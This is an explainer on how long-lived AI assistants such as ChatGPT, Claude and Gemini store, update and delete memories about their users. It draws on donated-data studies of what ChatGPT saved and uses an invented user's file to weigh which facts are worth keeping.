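# What Long-Lived AI Assistants Should Remember About Their Users

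## What is an assistant's memory of its user, and how does it work?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are chat programs that run on a large language model, which is software trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more of it. The model itself retains nothing between conversations, so since 2024 the companies have added a memory. The program keeps notes about the user, potentially for years, and shows them to the model in later conversations. Each stored statement, such as "the user is vegetarian", is called a memory entry. A person or a piece of software must choose which entries to write, merge, update, use and delete, and these choices together are called memory curation.

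*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), an explainer from the law firm ZwillGen, separates three of the things people call "memory". The first is what the model learned in training, which is stored in billions of numerical parameters that don't change as a user chats. The second is the context, the text the model can use while it composes a reply, up to a maximum length called the context window. The third is what the application stores for future use, often in something much like an ordinary database. When ChatGPT brings up a user's dog, the application has found a note about the dog and pasted it into the context. The model itself has not learned about the dog, so the application will have to do this again next time.

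Whether a fact is in a stored note or in the model's parameters determines what a user can do about a mistake. A company can show her a stored note, correct it or erase it, but it has no comparably simple way to do this with a fact that training has spread across the parameters. However, stored text can end up in training. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models while the relevant setting is on.

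Assistants rely on selected notes about their users, rather than full transcripts, largely because notes cost less to process. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, give two other reasons. Months of conversation outgrow even the largest context windows, and real conversations change subject so often that one remark about diet can be buried under hours of talk about programming. They tested their memory system, Mem0, on ten long conversations of about 26,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). Compared with giving the model the whole history, Mem0 used over 90% fewer tokens, and its 95th-percentile response time (the time within which 95% of requests finished) was 91% lower.

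Ruth is an invented user who has used the same assistant for a year. The table shows seven entries from her file, each beside what happened in the conversation.

| What happened in the conversation | The entry |
|---|---|
| Ruth asked several times for shorter replies | User prefers short answers |
| She asked for a satay recipe without peanuts, because of her allergy | User has a peanut allergy |
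| She mentioned a report due in September | User has a deadline in September |
| She asked about train seats and added that she is pregnant | User is pregnant |
| She described her brother's drinking before a family visit | User's brother drinks heavily |
| She wrote that a certain supplement cures migraine | User believes a supplement cures migraine |
| She asked about cheap flights and a household budget | User is anxious about money |

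The system inferred the last one, which Ruth never said. The brother is a third party, someone who appears in the user's file without having taken part in the conversation.

### The life of a memory entry

Researchers divide the process in different ways. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025), a survey of the field, divides it into formation, evolution and retrieval. For the person the notes describe, a finer division is more useful: extraction, storage, updating, retrieval, use and deletion. The system could have done something different at each of these steps.

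Extraction turns a conversation into memory entries. Mem0 gives a language model each new pair of messages, typically one from the user and the reply, along with a running summary of the conversation and the ten messages before the pair. The model then lists the facts worth keeping. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) distinguishes three ways that systems decide what to keep: following fixed rules, such as summarising every so many turns; instructing a model to decide; and training a model to decide well.

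Companies have different rules for storing sensitive information. By default, Claude stores nothing about health, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example of what Claude can store when the setting for sensitive topics is on. So by default Claude would leave Ruth's pregnancy out of her file, and presumably her peanut allergy too. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if the user shares it.

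Extraction also involves choosing how to word an entry. Ruth's message about the supplement could be stored as "user believes a supplement cures migraine", "user has migraines", or "the supplement works for the user's migraines". The first records an opinion, the second a health condition that she may not have, and the third a medical claim that nobody has checked. A system can also infer things the user never stated. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend, after which the system infers that the allergy has gone. Gaertner (2026) writes in *A Durable Synthesis of You* that a memory log holds "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". That describes "anxious about money" accurately but is too strong for the peanut allergy, which Ruth stated outright.

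An entry may be stored as a line in a list, a short file on one topic, or part of a memory summary, a running description of the user that the system composes from many conversations and rewrites over time. Developers also use databases of embeddings, strings of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and graphs, which record people and things as points and the relations between them as lines. In a plain list, "peanut allergy" and "anxious about money" look equally certain. Judging later how far to trust each one requires provenance, a record of whether an entry came from the user, from an inference or from a document. *MemOS* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system modelled on a computer's operating system. The system wraps each memory in a unit called a MemCube, which carries the memory's provenance and version along with its content.

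For each new fact, Mem0 fetches the ten most similar stored entries, and a language model picks one of four operations: add the fact as a new entry, extend an existing entry, delete an entry that the fact contradicts, or do nothing. If Ruth's report slips from September to October, Mem0 deletes the September entry. A variant of Mem0 that stores facts as a graph keeps the old relation but marks it invalid, so the system can still determine that the deadline moved. Another system, Zep, keeps a more detailed history. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes it as a graph of raw messages, the facts extracted from them and summaries of related clusters, with four times attached to each fact: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it and when the system retired it.

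Retrieval selects stored entries and gives them to the model. The simplest method is to show the model every entry at the start of each conversation. Mem0 instead compares the embedding of the user's question with those of the stored entries and returns the closest. This works well for finding an entry about a peanut allergy when the user asks "suggest a Thai dinner". It may work less well for "what can I take to the office party?", which needs the same entry but resembles it less. Du describes the general difficulty as getting the most useful records from a method that finds the most similar ones. Retrieval can also leave stored information unused. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) reports that Zep's retrieval ignores the times recorded in its graph. In MemOS, a scheduler chooses which memory units to activate for the current task. It can also move a memory from stored text into the model's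 working state or parameters, so the same fact can move between the three kinds of memory that Loomba and Leong distinguish.

After an entry is retrieved into its context, a model may rely on it, ignore it or include it where it isn't wanted. In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison gave ChatGPT a photograph of a dog and asked it to add a pelican costume. ChatGPT added the costume, but it also put a large sign in the background reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. Willison (2025) recounts in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* that ChatGPT explained the sign partly by saying he had mentioned the place before. Users can reduce later references to a fact without erasing its source by choosing ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option.

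ChatGPT stores a saved memory, which is an entry on a list the user can read, separately from the conversation it came from, so deleting one leaves the other in place. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact to delete both, along with any copy in files or connected apps. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

The steps also feed one another. Du writes the loop as two equations, given here without their time indices:

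a = π(x, R(M, x), g)

M′ = U(M, x, a, o, r)

In the first, the model π produces a reply a from the user's message x, the memories that the retrieval function R finds in M for that message, and the current goals g. In the second, the update function U produces the next memory state M′ from the old memory, the message, the reply, and any feedback o or reward r that followed. Because the reply feeds into the update, a memory can lead to new evidence for itself. With "anxious about money" in its context, the assistant might offer Ruth only budget hotels. She books one, and her booking becomes further evidence of anxiety about money in the next round of extraction. Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps, and in this case nothing Ruth did would look like a reason to correct it.

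### How the designs changed

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT on 13 February 2024. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives everyday examples, such as remembering that a user owns a coffee shop, or that a user's toddler loves jellyfish and might like a birthday card showing one in a party hat. Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, found that the instructions at the top of each conversation gave the model a tool called "bio". Any text the model sent to this tool appeared in the context of later conversations, and the user could read the notes in settings and delete them one by one.

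OpenAI launched this list of saved memories in April 2024. Two years later, OpenAI's *Dreaming* described the list's faults. ChatGPT saved entries only during the conversation, and mostly in response to strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember a trip. It lost any details it didn't save, and its saved entries became outdated.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a second mechanism, which it calls dreaming. A background process goes through past chats and writes a profile of the user without being asked. Willison got the model to print his. It had sections on how he likes his answers, topics he had discussed and "helpful user insights", and it included his town, his fondness for pelicans and the observation that he often cross-checks information. It also included statistics, such as 9 of his last 121 messages being rated as bad "interaction quality". The application put the whole profile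 into every new conversation. He granted that the details were fairly well chosen, but he objected to his lack of control, because he could browse and prune the old notes but not the profile.

The two mechanisms ran side by side for a year because, OpenAI said, dreaming was not good enough to work alone. A rebuilt version that can work alone began rolling out on 4 June 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*). OpenAI reports better recall on its own tests and a roughly fivefold cut in the computing needed to serve free users. Instead of loading a fixed list, ChatGPT now looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a reply. Users also get a memory summary that they can read and correct. This only partly answers Willison's complaint, because OpenAI describes the summary as a high-level view that may omit things the system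 can draw on.

Some users miss the list of saved memories. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user explains that the saved entries had served as a "lightweight configuration layer", more like settings than recollections. Automatic rewriting is a defect when entries are used this way. Users can still switch back to the list where OpenAI offers the option.

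Anthropic's *Release notes* date the first version of Claude's memory to August 2025, when paying users became able to ask Claude to search their old chats. The memory feature itself reached business teams that September, individual subscribers from October and free users in March 2026. It composed a single summary of the user's chats, rewrote it every 24 hours and supplied it to each new conversation. Each project, a separate workspace in Claude, had its own summary, which Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* presented as a way to keep confidential work apart.

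On 10 July 2026 Anthropic replaced the daily summary with individual entries, grouped by topic, which Claude reads and updates during the conversation. If Ruth mentions her September deadline in one chat, Claude can already take it into account in the next. On 25 August Anthropic extended this memory to Cowork, its product for longer tasks, and let users open, edit or delete each topic file.

So within about six weeks, OpenAI moved its users from a list of entries towards a composed summary, and Anthropic moved its users from a summary to a list. Each company was fixing the weakness of its existing design. A summary can incorporate a year of small changes without anyone maintaining it, while separate entries let Ruth find the line about money and delete it.

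Anthropic's change made it harder for users to keep a conversation out of memory. With the daily summary, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from memory within a day. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that the new entries survive the deletion of the chat they came from, so the user has to delete them separately. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* adds that writing entries during the chat removes the pause at the end, when a user might have decided that the exchange was not worth keeping.

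Google has since given Gemini a memory summary that users can view and edit, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*. In March 2026 Google also released a tool for importing memories from other assistants. In its demonstration, which Gaertner describes, a user pastes a block of text into Gemini and adds it with one click. If Ruth moved her file this way, Gemini would receive "anxious about money" as one more line of text, but the conversations about flights and budgets would remain with the old assistant.

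## What do assistants store about people today?

In early 2026, people who downloaded their ChatGPT data received both their conversations and the entries ChatGPT had saved about them. Two groups of researchers asked users to donate these downloads, and most of what outsiders know about real memory files comes from those donations.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT data donated by 80 people, nearly all in Europe or the United States, whom they recruited through the research website Prolific. Each donor had held at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT over at least 90 days of active use. The donors obtained their files under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union law that gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The files recorded each use of the "bio" tool, which writes saved memories,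 so the researchers could match every memory with the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 saved memories, from 65 of the 80 donors.

The second collection is larger. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete histories between December 2025 and February 2026. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella extracted 12,112 entries about 766 of these people and had OpenAI's GPT-5 label each one for categories such as personal data, health, passwords and mentions of other people. The analysis took a few hours and cost under $10. Garimella calls it a first pass and warns that the results "may not be fully correct".

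### What the entries contain

About 65% of Garimella's entries held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. One user was building a web application, and another was learning intermediate Mandarin. Ruth's "User prefers short answers" is the same kind of entry. Names appeared in 14.6% of entries, occupations and employers in 5.8%, locations in 4.2% and family details in 3.7%. Twenty-nine entries gave a postcode or address.

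Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label their entries. It labeled 28% as containing personal data, which the GDPR defines as information about an identifiable person, and 7% as containing "special category" data, such as health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. These percentages are approximate because human annotators agreed with the model's labels only 74% of the time.

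Such entries are a small part of any one file, but a large share of users have at least one:

| Study | What the entry contains | Share of entries | Share of users with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Personal data | 28% | 91% |
| Dash and colleagues | Special category data | 7% | 54% |
| Dash and colleagues | Psychological information | 52% | 97% |
| Garimella | Identifying details of a third party | 5.8% | 27% |
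| Garimella | Highly sensitive matters, such as addiction or immigration status | 0.7% | 6% |

The figure for psychological information is less alarming than it sounds, because 73% of these entries fell under "desires", which includes ordinary preferences and goals. Ruth's liking for short answers would count. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries, or about 7% of all entries. Some of the psychological entries are intimate, though. One records a fear of failure in career decisions, and another records that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family.

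As of January 2026, OpenAI stated on its help page that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asked. Yet 35% of the donors had health information in their files. User requests can't account for all the special category data, because 7% of entries contained such data and only 4% followed a request of any kind.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports a much higher figure for health. It grouped the entries in the collection Garimella used by conversation and found health disclosures in 41% of the resulting 7,051 records. However, 62% of those disclosures were of a user's age, gender or occupation, and another 17% concerned diet, exercise and similar habits. Symptoms, stigmatised conditions, names of clinics or doctors, and patient identifiers together made up about 7% of all records. The 41% also conflicts with the study's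 own risk scores. The model that assigned them gave 82% of the records the lowest score, which its instructions reserved for general text or text with no personal health data.

The worst entries in Garimella's collection are few and very specific. Two contained working credentials that users had typed in to get help: a student's database username and password, copied from a homework question, and a token that would give access to an account with an analytics service. Keeping a homework password seems unlikely to improve any later conversation with ChatGPT. Another 23 entries held medical records, including one list of six drugs with most of their doses. One entry recorded missed mortgage payments and the threat of foreclosure.

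Garimella found more third parties than expected. The 703 entries about them recorded children's names and ages, spouses' employers, colleagues' opinions of the user and the behaviour of former partners. None of these people had agreed to be in the file, and they have no way to find out that they are.

Among the 577 users with at least three entries, the model also detected signs in the files that 13.5% relied on ChatGPT for financial advice and 11.1% for medical advice.

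### Who asked for them

ChatGPT wrote nearly all of these entries without being asked. Dash and colleagues searched the message that triggered each entry for words such as "remember", "store", "save" and "forget", and found one in only 84 cases, or 4%. Garimella used a model to check for requests and found signs of one in 0.6% of entries. Zaman and Hoque, who searched the same collection as Dash and colleagues in several languages and allowed for misspellings, put the share at 4.6%.

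The last two figures come from the same donors, so the gap between them must be due mostly to method. Keyword searches both overcount and undercount requests to store something. They include "help me save money" but miss "from now on, answer in French", which plainly asks for a lasting change. Even after any plausible correction for these errors, most saved memories would still be ones that users didn't ask the assistant to store.

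Users still choose what to type, and Dash and colleagues built a tool called Attribution Shield to help them phrase it. The tool predicts the entry ChatGPT would extract from a message, points out any personal data, and suggests a wording that asks the same thing without tying it to the user. For example, it suggests replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The prediction step needs little data. When the researchers gave freely available models either ten examples or about 87 entries from five users, they rated roughly four in five of the predictions as close to the real entry.

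They tested the rewording on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that at least 94% of the new versions revealed less about the user, and human annotators thought around nine in ten still got an equally useful answer. The test did not measure whether ChatGPT went on to save less. It might not, because a series of impersonal questions can still support an inference, as Ruth's questions about flights and budgets did. Some questions also can't be answered usefully without personal details, such as when a woman asks what her own symptoms and blood test suggest.

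### The aggregation problem

Attribution Shield checks each message for what it reveals, but facts that are harmless on their own can identify a person when combined. Garimella calls this the aggregation problem and gives an example with three entries: the user is from Berlin, is a senior data engineer at the software company SAP, and has a wife called Maria who is pregnant with their second child. Garimella thinks a stranger with all three entries could probably find the user in two LinkedIn searches.

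Each added fact narrows down who the user could be. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a city has two million adults, 2,000 of them work for the user's company, and 40 of those employees have the user's job title. Knowing that the user's wife is called Maria and is pregnant would very likely identify which of the 40 it is. A rule that screens each entry separately for sensitive content could allow the city, the employer and the job title. To catch the combination, a system has to compare each new entry with what it already stores.

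Garimella had the model assess all of each user's entries together. It rated 83% of the 577 users at medium risk of re-identification and 13 users (2.3%) at high risk. The high ratings came from combinations such as a name with an address or phone number, or a name with an employer, an occupation and a city. Seventeen users had eight or more demographic attributes on file. The model's ratings are untested, because Garimella did not try to identify anyone, and the paper gives no probability for a "medium" risk. People may be easier to identify from the original files, because the donation software removed some names and email addresses before upload.

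A model can often infer personal facts about users even after their explicit self-descriptions are removed. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, took the chat histories of 1,057 donors from the same collection and deleted every message that a model had flagged as an explicit self-description, such as "as a single mother". They then asked Llama 3.3, an open model, to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket from what remained. On F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. A memory file is far shorter than a chat history and would give a model less to work with, but the first 5% of a history already contained most of the signal for country and gender.

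The model's errors followed stereotypes. It tended to assume that people discussing technical topics were men and that people with fluent English were American. As a result, it misidentified half of the women as men and placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain. It did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. An assistant that saved inferences like these would repeatedly save the same false information about the same groups.

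### Grounded entries and accurate entries

Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared in the user's history, which they report as 84% of entries being "directly grounded" in what users had said. That history included the entries ChatGPT had written earlier. The overlap was 47% when they compared entries with the triggering message alone. Part of the 84% may therefore be ChatGPT repeating its own earlier wording, and the researchers suggest that earlier entries influence later ones.

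Word overlap between an entry and a user's message is also weak evidence that the assistant understood the message. If Ruth writes "my brother drinks heavily", the entry "User drinks heavily" takes two of its three words from her message but attributes her brother's drinking to her.

In a second, more informative test from the same study, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers rated 50 entries themselves and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. In one weakly supported case, a user had asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT had saved "User likes Nirvana". Some unsupported entries probably did have a source, since GPT-4o had no access to files that users had uploaded. One such entry was the user's name, saved after the user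 uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter.

An entry can restate the user's words exactly and still be false, because people joke, guess, write fiction and ask questions on behalf of friends. An entry that repeated Ruth's claim about the supplement would count as grounded whether or not the claim was true. An entry that was right in March but wrong by September would also still count as grounded. Omissions don't lower the score either, so a file that recorded Ruth's fondness for satay but left out her peanut allergy could score 100%.

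Researchers would have to ask users about their own entries to find out how many are true, and neither study reports doing so. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) comes closer, reporting interviews in which users complained of flawed recall. One who objected to over-summarising wanted to edit the memory personally, with "no need for the LLM to refine". These interviews show that errors bother people, but they can't establish how common errors are.

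### Newer designs and other assistants

Both collections predate OpenAI's June 2026 redesign of ChatGPT's memory. They were already incomplete when they were made, because the researchers counted only what the bio tool had written and not the profile that ChatGPT composed in the background. OpenAI says memory can now also draw on stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region, so it may hold facts that the user never typed into a chat. The new system also depends less on explicit requests, so the share of remembered facts that users asked for has probably fallen further.

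The choice of donors could also bias the figures in either direction. People who hand over years of conversations for a fee probably have less to hide than those who refuse, which would make sensitive entries look rarer than they are. But Dash and colleagues admitted only fairly heavy users, who have had more time to accumulate entries of every kind.

Almost nothing comparable exists for other assistants. Zaman and Hoque found no field for memory entries in the data that Claude and Gemini let users export. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) fed the details of invented people to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion chatbot Replika, and found that the assistants stored a wide range of personal details, including health. But an experiment with invented people can't show what is in real users' files. ChatGPT's own exports no longer seem to contain memory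 entries either, as Zaman and Hoque noted in September 2026, so researchers who want to repeat these studies on the current design will need another way to get them.

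## How should an assistant decide whether a fact is worth keeping?

ChatGPT wrote nearly all of the entries in those donated files without being asked, so it had to decide thousands of times whether a remark was worth keeping. Some of its choices were poor, such as saving the student's database password, which had almost no future use and could do damage if it leaked. Ruth's peanut allergy also comes up rarely, but it can matter a great deal when it does. To tell such cases apart, an assistant should consider how often a fact will matter, how much trouble it is to ask again, how long the fact stays true, where it came from, what harm it could do, and whom it concerns.

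### What to consider

How often a fact matters depends on what it changes. Chen and Paracha (2026), in *Leto*, define the value of a memory as the difference it makes to the result:

U(x, M) = y(x, M) − y(x, ∅)

Here x is the user's request, M is the memory the model receives, ∅ is no memory, and y is 1 if the answer succeeds and 0 if it fails. A memory can therefore score 1, 0 or −1. In the paper's example, a wheelchair user asks for a hotel without mentioning the wheelchair. Without a memory of the wheelchair, the assistant books a hotel the user can't use. Most facts score 0 in most conversations, and the assistant has to guess how many future requests a fact would change.

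Asking again often takes little effort. Ruth can retype a passport number in a few seconds, and an assistant planning a dinner can ask about allergies. But it can't ask about everything, and users leave things out. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) tested this with invented users and three models, including Claude Sonnet 4. When the prompts included background that people would realistically disclose, safety scores for the most vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4 out of 7. The same answers still scored a point higher when the judge ignored the user's circumstances. Users who repeat themselves probably get only part of the benefit that a fuller record could provide.

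Facts also differ in how long they stay true. An allergy can last for life, a pregnancy lasts for months, and a September deadline is useless in October. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes A-MAC, a system that scores each candidate entry from 0 to 1 on future usefulness, support in the conversation, novelty, recency and type of content. It multiplies each score by a learned weight and saves the entry if the total reaches a threshold. The recency score halves about every 69 hours after the user mentions a fact, regardless of how long the fact remains true. The type score captures durability better because it ranks preferences and statements of identity above passing states. On a test of which entries deserved saving, removing the type score cut A-MAC's F1 from 0.583 to 0.476, while removing recency cut it only to 0.570.

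How far to trust an entry depends on where it came from. The inferred "anxious about money" deserves less trust than the allergy, since anyone saving for a wedding might ask the same questions. A-MAC checks whether the conversation supports an entry by measuring how much their wording overlaps. This catches details the model made up, but not false claims the user made.

A stored fact can do harm if the assistant brings it into an answer where it doesn't belong, or if someone else reads it. A-MAC scores neither risk. Chen and Paracha argue for keeping every conversation because unhelpful information only takes up storage, while a missing detail spoils every later request that depends on it. Their answer to the first risk is that Leto can hold an entry without showing it to the model, but they don't address the risk of someone else reading it. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents,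 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, point out that the longer memories last, the more likely someone is to misuse, subpoena or steal them.

People think more kinds of information can harm them than the usual legal lists cover. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) surveyed 146 adults in the United States about things they had told an AI assistant and later wanted it to forget. The study sorted the 179 incidents into 15 categories, which included health, money and religion, but also loneliness, low self-esteem and tensions with people outside the family. People also drew distinctions within ordinary subjects. A user may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for another job.

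If the assistant remembers her brother's drinking, Ruth gets better advice, but he bears much of the risk. A less specific entry, such as "User wants help preparing for family visits", would often provide most of the benefit without mentioning him.

### Putting numbers on Ruth's file

A simple sum can combine these considerations. For a single entry:

Net value = (conversations where the fact matters × benefit) − (conversations where the assistant misuses it × harm) − (chance of exposure × severity)

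Storing a fact benefits Ruth less if she can easily repeat it. How long the fact stays true and where it came from mostly affect the risk of misuse, because a stale or mistaken entry leads to bad answers. The assessment of harm and its severity should include everyone the entry could hurt, including her brother.

These figures are invented for illustration. They cover Ruth's next 200 conversations, and one point is roughly the value of sparing her a small annoyance. Suppose remembering her peanut allergy helps in 10 of those conversations and is worth 10 points each time, mainly because it might prevent an allergic reaction. Twice, the assistant leaves peanuts out of a dish she is cooking for somebody else, which loses a point each time. There is also a 1% chance that a stranger reads the entry, which would lose 50 points. The total is 10 × 10 − 2 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 97.5, so the assistant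 should keep the entry.

The pregnancy also matters in 10 conversations, but remembering it adds only 2 points each time, because Ruth usually mentions it herself when it's relevant. Four times, the assistant brings it up when she doesn't want it to, or assumes she is still pregnant after a miscarriage, which subtracts 5 points each time. Exposure has a severity of 1,000 because her employer might find out before she has decided what to tell them. The total is 10 × 2 − 4 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −10, so by default the assistant should not keep the fact.

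| Entry | Matters × benefit | Misuse × harm | Exposure × severity | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers short answers | 150 × 1 | 20 × 1 | 0.01 × 0 | 130 |
| Has a peanut allergy | 10 × 10 | 2 × 1 | 0.01 × 50 | 97.5 |
| Has a deadline in September (entry expires) | 8 × 3 | 2 × 1 | 0.01 × 10 | 21.9 |
| Brother drinks heavily | 3 × 3 | 2 × 4 | 0.01 × 500 | −4 |
| Is pregnant | 10 × 2 | 4 × 5 | 0.01 × 1,000 | −10 |
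| Is anxious about money | 5 × 1 | 10 × 2 | 0.01 × 100 | −16 |
| Believes a supplement cures migraine | 2 × 1 | 3 × 6 | 0.01 × 20 | −16.2 |

The answer changes if Ruth asks the assistant to remember her pregnancy. Her request is evidence that she is tired of repeating it and wants the assistant to take it into account, so the benefit might rise from 2 to 4 and the unwelcome uses fall from four to one. The total becomes 10 × 4 − 1 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 25. The exposure term stays at 10 because her request doesn't make other people less likely to read the entry. A request to remember something similar about her brother would carry less weight, since she can't accept the risk of exposure on his behalf.

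Small changes to an entry can affect its score as much as a request can. The deadline is worth keeping only because it expires. If the assistant kept asking about the report after Ruth had handed it in, 30 reminders at a point each would lower the total to −6.1. The supplement scores worst because an assistant might treat her belief as fact and recommend the product. An entry that marked the claim as unverified would score higher, and it could become useful if she later asked about a medicine that interacts with the supplement.

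The exposure figures are the least reliable part of the calculation because nobody knows how likely a particular entry is to leak. If the chance is 0.1% instead of 1%, the pregnancy scores −1, and at 5% it scores −50. The allergy scores above 90 even at 10%. The arithmetic is therefore most reliable for the allergy, which most people would decide to keep without it.

Adding up entries one at a time has another flaw, which Krause and Horvitz (2014), in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services*, identified when they studied personalised web search. They scored whole sets of facts:

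F(A) = U(A) − λC(A)

A is the set of facts about the user, U is how much those facts help the search engine predict which page the user wants, C is the privacy cost, and λ sets how the two are weighed against each other. C combines how easily the facts identify the user with how sensitive people consider them. Each extra fact tends to help less than the one before, because the engine already has most of the information it needs. It also tends to add more to C, which is the aggregation problem that Garimella described.

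They tested this on 247,684 searches by 9,523 volunteers, with 31 facts available about each search, and set λ from a survey with 1,451 responses. Their method selected seven facts. It first chose occupation, the most valuable single fact, but later dropped it because people considered it sensitive and the other facts already supplied most of the same help. For Ruth's file, the assistant would compare F(A) with and without the new entry.

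### One decision after another

Ruth's table also treats each choice as final, whereas an assistant goes on choosing for as long as she uses it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Heuristics*, describe memory as a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, in a framework they call DAM. At each step t the system observes a state S, which includes the current message, a summary of the past and information about the memory store. It then takes an action A: what to read, what to add and what to delete. After that, new information W arrives that the system didn't control, such as Ruth's next question. The aim is to choose actions that maximise

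E[Σ γᵗ C(Sₜ, Aₜ, Wₜ₊₁)]

C is the gain from each decision (unlike in Krause and Horvitz's formula, where it is a privacy cost), γ is a number below 1 that makes distant gains count for less than near ones, and E is the average over possible futures. One part of the system proposes entries to add, and another proposes entries to delete. Each proposal includes an estimate of its long-term value and of how uncertain that estimate is. A final component compares the proposals and can block an action that is both uncertain and irreversible, usually a deletion.

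DAM distinguishes entries that have low value from entries whose value is uncertain, which a simple score would confuse. Suppose Ruth hasn't mentioned food for six months. A rule that deletes anything unused for that long would remove her allergy, while DAM would treat the record's value as uncertain, because six months of silence is weak evidence about whether the allergy will matter at the next dinner. Du warns that systems that compress their notes heavily can make the same error, dropping a rare fact that proves critical weeks later. He adds that an assistant doing medical triage can't take the risks with an allergy record that a casual recipe recommender can.

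Thinking in sequences also shows when an assistant can safely wait. Little is lost if it doesn't save the pregnancy today, because Ruth will probably mention it again and it can reconsider then. It may not get another chance to save the allergy before it matters, since the next relevant message may be a request for dinner that doesn't mention peanuts. Sun and colleagues apply their caution mainly to deletion, but exposure is also irreversible, because deleting the pregnancy entry doesn't help once Ruth's employer has read it. An assistant that guarded only against forgetting would keep far too much, so a veto should also cover uncertain additions whose exposure could do serious harm.

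DAM is a way of describing the problem. Sun and colleagues offer no new algorithm, report no experiments, and discuss privacy only when considering how to extend the framework to several users or shared memory. They also acknowledge that the value estimates would be hard to learn, because if a system deletes a constraint now and gives a bad answer a hundred steps later, it is hard to trace the mistake to the deletion.

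### Keeping what was hard to predict

*What Deserves Memory* (Ma, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes Nemori, a system that stores what it failed to predict from its existing knowledge, rather than forecasting what will be useful. Nemori groups messages into episodes and writes a short cue for each, such as "user asked for a satay recipe". A language model uses the cue and the facts already on file to predict what happened in the episode, then compares its prediction with the real conversation and extracts whatever it missed. By the tenth time Ruth asks for a shorter reply, Nemori can predict the request and stores nothing new, but it would store her first request for satay without peanuts.

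The method works well on tests of recall. Ma and colleagues compared two ways of extracting facts on LoCoMo, a collection of ten long dialogues with 1,540 questions about them. With GPT-4o mini, the facts that Nemori had failed to predict produced a score of 65.0 out of 100, against 52.0 for facts extracted directly. With GPT-4.1 mini, the scores were 74.9 and 65.5. Two other memory systems stored 45% to 64% less text when given Nemori's facts instead of raw messages, and their average scores changed by no more than about 4%.

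But surprise measures novelty. Ruth's pregnancy and her brother's drinking would both count as surprising under Nemori's test. A passport number is about as unpredictable as text can be, so a system that relied on surprise alone would be especially likely to store one. Prediction helps avoid duplicates, but a system still needs another test to decide whether it should have the fact at all. Nemori also keeps an account of each episode along with the original messages, so its filter on facts does little to limit what a thief could read.

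Usefulness alone gives an assistant little reason to be selective about what it stores. When Zhang and colleagues tuned A-MAC, the best threshold admitted 83% of candidates and gave an F1 of 0.571, compared with 0.529 when everything was admitted. This small gap helps explain why Chen and Paracha keep everything and focus on choosing what the model sees. Their results support that focus. On PrefEval, which tests whether a model follows a preference the user stated earlier, GPT-4o mini did so in 3.3% of cases when it had the entire history in its context. With Leto, which puts a short profile of the user into every conversation, accuracy was 60.5%. If only the answers mattered, storing everything and retrieving carefully would be a reasonable policy. The case for leaving things out rests largely on harm, which these tests don't measure.

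### Fixed rules

An assistant can avoid much of this estimating by following rules for categories of facts. Anthropic announced a three-tier rule in August 2026. By default, Claude keeps everyday context, such as the user's projects, working style and the people in their life. It stores information about health, race, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and similar subjects only if the user has switched on a setting for sensitive topics. It never stores government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even at the user's request, and Anthropic's help page now also lists financial account numbers among these exclusions.

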